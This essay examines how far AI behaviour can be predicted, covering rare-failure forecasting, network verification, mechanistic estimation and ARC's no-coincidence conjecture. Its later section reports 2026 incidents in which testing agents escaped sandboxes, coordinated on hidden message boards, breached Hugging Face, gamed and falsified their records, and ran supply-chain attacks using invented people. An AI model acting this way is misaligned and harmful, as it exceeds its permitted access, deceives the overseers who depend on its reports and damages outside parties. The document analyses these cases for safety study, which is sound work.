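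Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors came to less than two percentage points.

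The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the ten most dangerous.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 different descriptions of its job and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast its highest probability of choosing the bad answer, with an average error of 5 percentage points. In the cases that matter most, where no description in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. A multiple-choice answer may also be a poor predictor of what a model would do when it can act.

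Even if no single query is dangerous, the total risk can be high. A hundred thousand queries that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of triggering a behaviour have about an 86% chance of triggering it at least once.

These experiments extended the forecasts by at most a factor of a thousand, whereas popular models receive billions of queries a day. Forecasting further assumes that the same trend continues, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a small test may miss the extreme cases.

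Examples of the rare behaviour would help researchers study it before release. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for finding realistic examples, using behaviours that are simple to detect, such as swearing or switching languages. No earlier training method did better than collecting examples by repeatedly sampling from the model, then training a copy to produce more of them. This baseline needs some examples to start with, so it is least useful for the behaviours that are hardest to find.

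### When use differs from the tests

Both the 3/n rule and the method of Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries are a random sample of the queries people will send. Suppose 1% of real queries are of a kind the testers never thought of. Finding no failures in the tests then places no limit on the failure rate for those queries. If the model failed on all of them, a billion queries would include 10 million failures, more than 30 times what the rule seemed to allow.

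Jones and colleagues did not study such differences. They suggest testing on past queries or in small public trials, which deals with ordinary changes fairly well. But attackers look for whatever works and adapt when it stops working, and users find new uses for a model as it becomes more capable. A model that can tell a test from real use may also behave differently in the two. More testing of the same kind helps with none of these problems, because the extra trials still don't represent real use.

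### The fractal edge of training

Training can be extremely sensitive to its settings. In 2024, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein trained small networks while varying two hyperparameters, such as the step sizes for two layers. He mapped which combinations let training settle down and which made the numbers grow out of control. The boundary between the two regions was a fractal. In every set-up he tried, zooming in kept revealing new detail, even when the boundary was magnified more than ten billion times.

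He had good reason to look for this, because training is similar to the process that produces the Mandelbrot set, the most famous fractal. That set comes from repeating a simple formula and checking whether the result stays bounded. Training also repeats a fixed procedure, which can either stay bounded or blow up. Near the boundary between these outcomes, a change in the tenth decimal place of a step size can determine whether a network learns anything.

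But most combinations of settings aren't near the boundary, and engineers have good reason to avoid it. Lourie and colleagues also found that a larger share of settings works well for larger models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings gave a loss close to the best possible, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. This is a different measurement from Sohl-Dickstein's, and it doesn't show that the fractal disappears. It does help explain how scaling laws can be so accurate when training is so erratic near the boundary, since the laws describe well-tuned runs and engineers discard the failed ones.

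### Designing for predictability

Some researchers want to make the predictability of AI systems a goal in its own right. *Predictable artificial intelligence*, by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that each complete 62.5% of their journeys. One fails only on winding roads, another fails only in fog, and some fail in no obvious pattern. The owner of the first car can check a map to see whether it will complete a trip, but an owner whose car fails in no obvious pattern can't tell beforehand.

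The passengers need to know whether the car will get them there safely, not every turn it will make. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose a second program that predicts whether the first will succeed. They define a system's unpredictability as the smallest average error that any predictor with a given amount of resources can achieve, using a measure such as the Brier score. The limit matters because a predictor with unlimited resources could run the system and look at the result. Under this definition, predictability depends on what one wants to know and on the resources available to predict it.

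A designer could then release a system only for conditions where it usually succeeds and the predictor is usually right about it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a data team that uses a language model only on the items it is likely to get right and leaves the rest to people. This makes a mediocre system useful without improving it. Zhou and colleagues even say that developers should put predictability ahead of performance.

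A predictable system can still be worthless, though. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. They also give a program that sorts complaints at random into five departments a predictability of only 0.20, meaning that the best predictor would be right about its success 20% of the time. But a predictor that always predicted failure would be right 80% of the time. By this measure, a system can become more predictable just by failing more often, so the measure is useful only alongside a minimum standard of performance, which they propose elsewhere in the paper.

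Failing to find a good predictor doesn't prove that none exists, and the same is true of shortcuts in small programs. A predictor trained on a car's past journeys can also fail on a new kind of road, just as the car can.

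## Predicting a neural network from its weights

Tests show only how a neural network has behaved so far, but its owner also has the weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The weights and the input determine what the network computes. Neither has to be measured, so there is no measurement error for chaos to amplify. The difficulty is learning something about the network's behavior from the weights with less computation than running it on every input.

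### Guarantees for a region of inputs

The hardest predictions to make about a network are guarantees. Suppose an engineer wants to be sure that no tiny change to a photo of a stop sign will make a network label it as something else. She chooses a region of inputs, such as all pictures whose pixels each differ from the photo's by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. She also lists the outputs she wants to rule out, here every label except "stop sign". Verifying the network means proving that no input in the region produces a forbidden output. There are far too many pictures to test one by one.

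Most verification work is about networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Every ReLU is either on or off. If we knew which ones were on, the rest of the network would be linear arithmetic, and a standard method could quickly find a forbidden output or show that there is none. But 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> on-off patterns. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the number of patterns a verifier may have to check in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

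*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether a network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete, so it is as hard as 3-SAT in the worst case. The reason is that a 3-SAT formula can be turned into a network. Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the condition "A is true or B is false or C is true", a unit computes ReLU(B − A − C), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of these units is therefore 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, two more units for each variable x compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only at the two ends, and these differences are added into a second total. The formula can be satisfied exactly when both totals can be 0 at once, so a fast way to check that would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

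Verifiers avoid checking most of the patterns by calculating bounds. Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose if the engineer needs a guarantee that the sum never exceeds 1.5, but she can treat positive and negative x separately. In each half, one unit outputs 0, so the bound falls to 1 and she has her guarantee. The best tools alternate between bounding and splitting until they have an answer or run out of time. Like the busy beaver programs, they may return "unknown", and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually allow this.

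### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, and the latest results show fast progress on some networks. Katz and colleagues had tested their method on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its networks have 300 ReLUs each. Their runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. The competition also included 100 networks made from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four of the 13 tools solved them all.

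The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool proved all 18 properties in question, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel and some to the whole picture. It settled only 61.5% of 200 questions about two vision transformers, even though each has about 70,000 parameters and is about 2,000 times smaller, so size isn't the only obstacle. Transformers use more complicated arithmetic than switching units on and off, and bounds on that arithmetic tend to be looser.

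Another tool reported all 200 transformer properties as proved, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. A wrong answer on the transformer questions would have been hard to detect, because the people who set them had removed those with known counterexamples. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. The organisers eventually want every claimed guarantee to come with a proof that another program can check, like the busy beaver proof in Coq. Even then, many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round numbers, and the rounding can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

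These guarantees also cover very little of what a network does. One network in the competition labelled 85% of its test pictures correctly, but the winning tool could show for only 60% that the label was right and that small changes to the picture wouldn't alter it.

Language models are harder still. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that must guarantee something about a model for all texts up to a certain length, using only queries. In the worst case it has to try every text, which is impractical unless the length limit is very short. A verifier that reads the weights could do better in principle, but progress has been modest. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtains guarantees for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. They hold only for very small changes to the input, and only for attention (how much each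 token draws on earlier ones) in the first two layers.

### Calculating an average instead of sampling it

Computing only an average often takes much less work. For example, if the input z to a single ReLU follows the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the ReLU's average output is the integral of z × e<sup>−z²/2</sup>/√(2π) over all positive z, which is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The usual alternative is to draw random inputs and average the outputs. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.006, and making it ten times smaller takes a million samples.

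The formula gives a mechanistic estimate, meaning one calculated from the weights without running any sample inputs. A second layer makes this harder, because the units in the first layer may be related. Suppose x is standard normal, and a third ReLU receives ReLU(x) minus ReLU(−x). ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of about 0.341. If they were independent, the variance of their difference would be 0.682. A ReLU whose input is normal with mean 0 outputs 0.399 times the input's standard deviation on average, so we would estimate the third ReLU's average output as 0.399 × √0.682, or 0.329.

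This is too low, because one of the two units is always off when the other is on. Their covariance (the average of their product minus the product of their averages) is 0 − 0.399², or about −0.159. Subtracting it twice raises the variance to 1 and the estimate to 0.399, which is exactly right because the difference between the two units is x.

If the third unit receives the sum of the two instead, means and covariances aren't enough to calculate its average output exactly. The sum is the absolute value of x, which averages 0.798 and is never negative, so the third unit passes it on unchanged. But a bell curve with the same mean and variance includes some negative values. The third unit would set those negative values to zero, which raises the estimate to 0.824.

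Cumulants supply the missing information. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of the average of X × Y × Z that the means and covariances don't account for. When X, Y and Z are the same variable, it measures how lopsided that variable's distribution is. The fourth-order cumulants are the part of the average product of four variables that the first three orders don't account for, and so on. For a bell curve, all cumulants from the third order up are zero.

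### The presumption of independence

People also reason this way in mathematics, assuming that things are unrelated until they find a connection. For example, they can estimate how many pairs of primes below a million differ by 2, like 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, so if n and n + 2 were independent, there would be about 6,250 pairs. But if n is odd, n + 2 is odd as well, which makes a pair more likely, and divisibility by other small primes also affects the odds. Correcting for these effects raises the estimate to about 8,250. This is close to the true number, 8,169, even though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

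In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to make such reasoning precise. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems safe. They wanted a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proven result, the guess may change when someone supplies another argument. The estimate that the Antihydra machine will almost certainly never halt is an example, because it treats whether each number is odd or even as a coin toss.

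Christiano and colleagues left open whether any estimator can accept all the good arguments of this type without also accepting bad ones. Someone could push an estimate up to almost any value by mentioning only the connections that raise it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimate is probably too low, the estimate should already be higher.

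### Wide random networks

In May 2026, ARC published a case where estimates of this kind clearly beat sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks in which each unit feeds every unit in the next layer. They chose a network's weights at random, kept them fixed, and estimated the average of each of that network's outputs over independent standard normal inputs. Their method works through the network one layer at a time.

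1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. The means are 0, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, replace the ReLU with a sum of polynomials that approximates it well under a bell curve. Use this to calculate the cumulants of the outputs, up to some maximum order K.
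4. At the end, report the means.

A higher K makes the estimate more accurate but requires storing more numbers. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants and about 17 million third-order ones. Wu and colleagues found a way to compress the higher orders by a factor of about n, the number of units in a layer. They also had to take special care with cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, because otherwise the error didn't shrink as the networks got wider.

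Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε. Each run takes about n² operations for a network of width n, so the total is about n²/ε². They proved that their method needs only about n/ε². For a width of 1,000 and an error of 0.001, that is a billion operations instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. The proof requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the width grows, and the units to use polynomials instead of ReLUs, though they expect it to extend. The error must also be no larger than about 1/n, and must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For larger errors, they proved only that they can match sampling. These results are for the average over random weights, so some networks may be much harder to predict.

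In experiments, they used ReLU networks and found the true averages by running each network about 17 billion times. At a width of 256 with four hidden layers, the mean squared error of the best versions of the method was mostly 10 to 100 times lower than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, and in some cases more than 100 times lower. With two hidden layers, it was around 1,000 times lower. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The saving in running time is smaller than the saving in operations because, in the current software, steps that barely add to the operation count take up most of the time.

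The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers changed the last layer so that each output was 1 if a total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output the probability of exceeding 3. With about as much compute as 5,695 sample runs, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would almost certainly contain no such event, and the 3/n rule would then give only an upper bound of about one in 1,900.

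Random networks do nothing useful, however, so nobody needs to predict them. Training arranges the weights in ways the method doesn't account for. The researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random. They suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and think finding the structure will probably require the training history. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of the inputs, and nobody has one for the text people send to a chatbot.

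### Rare outputs of trained models

Some results cover trained networks, all of them small. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues used means and covariances in 2022 to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tries to estimate how likely a language model is to pick a particular unlikely token as its top choice for the next token, given random inputs of a certain kind. Plain sampling nearly always returns zero for such tokens, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> from one of 10<sup>−20</sup>.

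One of their methods runs the model on a set of inputs and records its internal state just before the output. It splits each record into a part that favours the chosen token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 runs produce 100 million artificial records. In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton said that methods that use the model's internals beat plain sampling.

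The method mixes the parts as if they were independent, but Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that it ensures only that they are uncorrelated. For example, a standard normal variable and its square are uncorrelated, even though the first determines the second. In practice, the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare outputs. Parulekar and Liu instead approach a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion, for example, could be reached through nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten.

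They tested both methods on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it. But predicting a single token from a four-layer model is still far from predicting a harmful plan from a deployed model.

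### Does every striking pattern have a reason?

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center expect mechanistic estimates to work far beyond random networks. Their *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the conjecture that reasoning about a network's mechanism can always do at least as well as sampling, given the history of how training or another process selected the network's weights. Wu and colleagues admit that this is bold. It implies, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play.

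A related conjecture, from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, is that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. Gowers was asking why mathematicians believe so many things that nobody has proved. They believe, for example, that a tenth of the digits of π are 7s in the long run. Nobody has proved this, but a different share would be an outrageous coincidence unless there were some reason for it, and nobody sees one. An example of a pattern that does have a reason is that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave 1, by 13 to 11 below 100. Mathematicians understand informally why, but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

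The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) proposes a version that people could prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which are chains of logic gates whose output always determines the input. A circuit that turns 60-bit strings into 60-bit strings has about a trillion inputs that end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, about a million of these should produce outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The probability that none do is about 10<sup>−455,000</sup>, so it would be an outrageous coincidence for a circuit to have that property.

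The conjecture is that a single fast program can check explanations for all such coincidences. The program would accept some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with the property, and would reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits. It may wrongly accept some of the other 1%, so an accepted explanation doesn't prove that a circuit has the property. If the program were never wrong, every true statement of this kind would have a short proof, which most complexity theorists doubt.

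If this is true and extends to neural networks, it would count against treating complex computations as unpredictable by default. If a network never did something that a random network would do constantly, there would be a reason short enough to write down and easy enough to check. Where a network has no such pattern, the presumption of independence should give good estimates of how often it behaves in a given way. Either way, someone could predict the network's coarse behaviour without running it on every input. Exact states could still be as hard to predict as Wolfram thinks, and so could the next bit of a good pseudorandom generator.

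But an explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it, like the two primes behind a time-lock puzzle. ARC hopes the training history will help find the explanation for a neural network, which is plausible but unproven.

Some circuits might also have the property by luck. Hilton points out that this depends on how many possibilities there are. If it takes ten bits to specify one, there are about a thousand, so a result with a 1% chance should turn up about ten times and needs no explanation. Luck isn't a serious worry for the 60-bit circuits, because there are fewer than 10<sup>10,000</sup> circuits with 1,000 gates of three bits each, far too few to expect an event with a probability of 10<sup>−455,000</sup> to happen by chance.

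Dunbar and Aaronson stated the conjecture for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), but are agnostic about whether it is true. The conjecture requires random networks that behave like random functions. They found that very wide networks behave this way only if their units are nonlinear and have an average output of zero for a standard normal input. A ReLU's average is 0.399, so ordinary ReLU networks don't qualify. Even networks that meet both conditions may have to be exponentially wide.

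Others doubt the principle itself. *refuting NCP*, a page of informal notes, suggests that the principle should hold for many systems that are easy to compress, but not in general. A counterexample is also hard to imagine, because anyone who could show that a circuit has the property would seem to have an explanation for it. Neyman replies that someone could refute the conjecture indirectly, by proving that every checking program misses some circuit, without saying which one. He also reports that ARC tried one suggested way of generating small circuits with the property, and that the reason they had it was obvious from looking at them. This is weak evidence, since the reason could be much harder to see in a large circuit. Hilton says ARC would give up the conjecture if someone proved that the property isn't rare among random circuits.

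## What AI systems did in use that was not foreseen

Nobody can yet calculate from a large model's weights how often it will do something harmful, so people learn about such behaviour mostly from tests and incidents. Anyone who thinks AI systems are unpredictable by default can point to a growing list of incidents. An incident report shows that something can happen, but not how often. Whether it also shows that the behaviour was unpredictable depends on who had predicted what beforehand, and in how much detail.

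### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the other agents and the internet. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and, to prove it had done so, retrieve a secret string of characters called a flag.

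Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents got into parts of the site's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't detect this until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

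Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. They had far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI programs, which they describe as often unreliable.

They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the intended weakness, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and submitting the flag would apparently have been enough.

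OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. So even people who have studied the agents' reasoning afterwards don't fully agree on what the agents' goal was.

### What people had expected

AI researchers had known about this kind of behaviour for years. They call it reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and OpenAI had published work on it a decade earlier. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which came out two months before the attack, agents had cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks that required eight hours or more, and about 25 of 44 incidents METR analysed involved deception.

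The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a benchmark in March 2026 that measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In April it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of the operators was. On 21 July, after the attack had ended, AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

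OpenAI had much more specific warnings. In May, agents in its training runs began leaving each other notes. By the end of the month, some had reached the internet without permission, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents that were taking the same hacking test and using an improvised message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the service they were using to communicate. It took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

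Someone could have predicted this new message board by assuming that agents would repeat what they had done the week before, without understanding the models' weights. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. This may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Security teams get many alerts, and to judge how much this one should have worried them, we would need to know how many similar alerts came to nothing. We would also need to know how many published warnings came to nothing, because someone who lists a hundred possible disasters will seem to have foreseen whichever one happens.

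The scale of the attack and the cooperation between agents did surprise experts. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had wrong when she began investigating, even though OpenAI had already disclosed the attack. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and wanted the answers. She didn't expect more than a thousand agents, or so many messages. She also didn't expect agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to try so hard to falsify their transcripts. In a typical reward hack from six months earlier, a single agent edited a test to make it pass, or opened an answer file it wasn't supposed to see.

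People had therefore predicted that some agents would cheat when a task was too hard, but not how far they would go. The most important prediction, a guarantee that the agents could not reach each other or the outside world, was wrong.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that rarely give up, and messages from other agents. But its own figures suggest that at least the impossible tasks weren't rare. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's designers say that some may have no solution. These 198 are 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when allowed to reason for longer. Someone who knew these patterns in advance could have identified which agents to watch, but not predicted what they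 would do.

### Counting the runs

However striking the story, we need to know how many agents had the chance to behave this way before we can tell whether one in two would do so or one in a million. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them used the message board.

This rate would be a poor guide to what the agents do once they can talk to each other. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused because it judged the attack malicious. A tester who ran the same agents one at a time, with no way to communicate, might have seen no attack like this, and the 3/n limit from that test wouldn't have applied to agents that could communicate.

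AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI gave seven models on simulated networks in July 2026. AISI ran the challenge 122 times in all and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to argue for accepting it, but a human maintainer refused.

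| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the behaviour came from one model, which is clear from the table but not from the story about the invented people. But 122 runs can't establish much. One bad run in 35, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 15%.

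Even these limits assume that the runs were independent, which is doubtful. AISI reports that a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained line of activity. That agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, where later agents found and used them. The nine runs with Mythos 5 therefore provide less evidence than nine independent runs would.

The rate of incidents also depends on which runs are counted. In 2026, Anthropic found that versions of its model Claude had gained access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents already known and no others as severe, a rate of less than one in two million. But all four happened in tests built by the same partner company, in which Claude was told that it had no internet access when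 it did. The rate for tests with that fault should be calculated from only the runs that had it, which are presumably far fewer.

### Three rates for one model

After its own incident, AISI built a safer way to measure the same behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which language models simulate the whole situation, so no action affects anything real. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

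The rates show that the behaviour became nearly five times as common from one of the newer models to the next. One anecdote about each model would not have revealed this increase. Because the test was repeatable, AISI could also change one condition and see the effect. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

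The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests, and the company describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for how often each model went beyond the target it was allowed to attack.

| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
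|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Runs with any unsanctioned action | 3% | No figure |
| AISI, simulation | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

These rates don't contradict each other, because the tests put the models in different situations and counted different things. They show that a model's failure rate depends on the situation, so GPT-5.6 Sol has no single rate of misbehaviour.

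Even small differences between a test and actual use can greatly change how an AI system behaves. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and instructions its customers get. AISI says the main limitation of its simulations is that the model may have noticed that its surroundings weren't real.

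### When testing gave warning in time

OpenAI has also suspended the launch of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the company did so because safeguards might not be enough to stop future models from doing what GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations.

If that was the reason, OpenAI predicted a broad feature of how the model might behave before any customer had used it. But because the company acted on the prediction, nobody can check whether it was right. Successful warnings of this kind leave no incident to report, so any collection of incidents will make AI systems look less predictable than they are.

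The best check would be to publish a failure rate before release and then measure the same rate in actual use. AISI measured a rate for GPT-6 Astra before release, but without the model's usual safeguards. OpenAI would have to provide the rate from actual use, since it has access to the records. Anthropic's review of 9.2 million transcripts suggests that searching records on this scale is practical.

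AISI's two sets of figures for GPT-5.6 Sol allow a much weaker comparison. At the simulation's rate of 6.3%, AISI would have seen about two bad runs out of 35 on the live internet, and it saw one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the simulation counted only completed attacks, and AISI built it after the live runs, using what it had learned from earlier incidents.

### Why incidents are weak evidence of unpredictability

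All the cases above happened in tests or training, where people keep full records and often switch off the safeguards. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Published incidents leave out both the times an agent did what its user wanted and the failures nobody noticed, so incident counts could make ordinary use look more or less dangerous than it is.

Faults in the tests also contributed to many of these failures. OpenAI's test included tasks that were probably impossible, and Anthropic's models had internet access they weren't supposed to have. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that the agent could succeed only by exceeding the intended limits. When testers are wrong about their own set-up, part of their surprise comes from that error, not the model. Still, AISI points out that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything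 they needed to solve the task properly. Ordinary users will also sometimes set impossible tasks or describe a situation wrongly, so these failures matter outside tests too.

The records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of their transcripts contained falsified entries, where an agent had run a different command from the one recorded. All the examples they noticed were small trials, but they can't rule out that they missed better ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

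Being surprised by a result doesn't prove that it was impossible to predict. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed.

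These experts wrongly forecast a yes-or-no outcome less than a year ahead. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The forecast was about a harder network than the one the models attacked, and it might have been right about that network. The two newer models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, so a tester who had seen a few runs could have predicted the rest.

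Investigators have to look at how a failure developed to learn whether anyone could have predicted it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether particular training runs reinforced it. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, but OpenAI has published some evidence from a later review of training records. The review showed that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious.

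The attack may have been more predictable than it seemed, because forecasters can extend trends like these. But OpenAI measured the trends only after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Similarly, AISI could design its simulations because earlier incidents had shown it which behaviour to test for. It calls finding failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

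## Who must prove what in AI safety

OpenAI believed that the agents it was testing could not reach each other or the outside world, and it was wrong. After an incident like that, many people want developers to prove that a system is safe before they go any further. Wolfram's claim seems to support them:

1. Complex computations are unpredictable by default.
2. An advanced AI system is a complex computation.
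3. Nobody can show that a system is safe without being able to predict it.
4. So developers must prove that an advanced AI system is safe before they proceed.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because the premises imply only that, by default, nobody can show that an advanced AI system is safe. To derive a duty to prove safety, we have to add the moral claim that people shouldn't build something that could do great harm until someone has shown it to be safe. No theorem about computation supports that claim. If premise 3 has no exceptions, nobody can fulfil this duty while the system stays unpredictable, so requiring proof amounts to banning the system.

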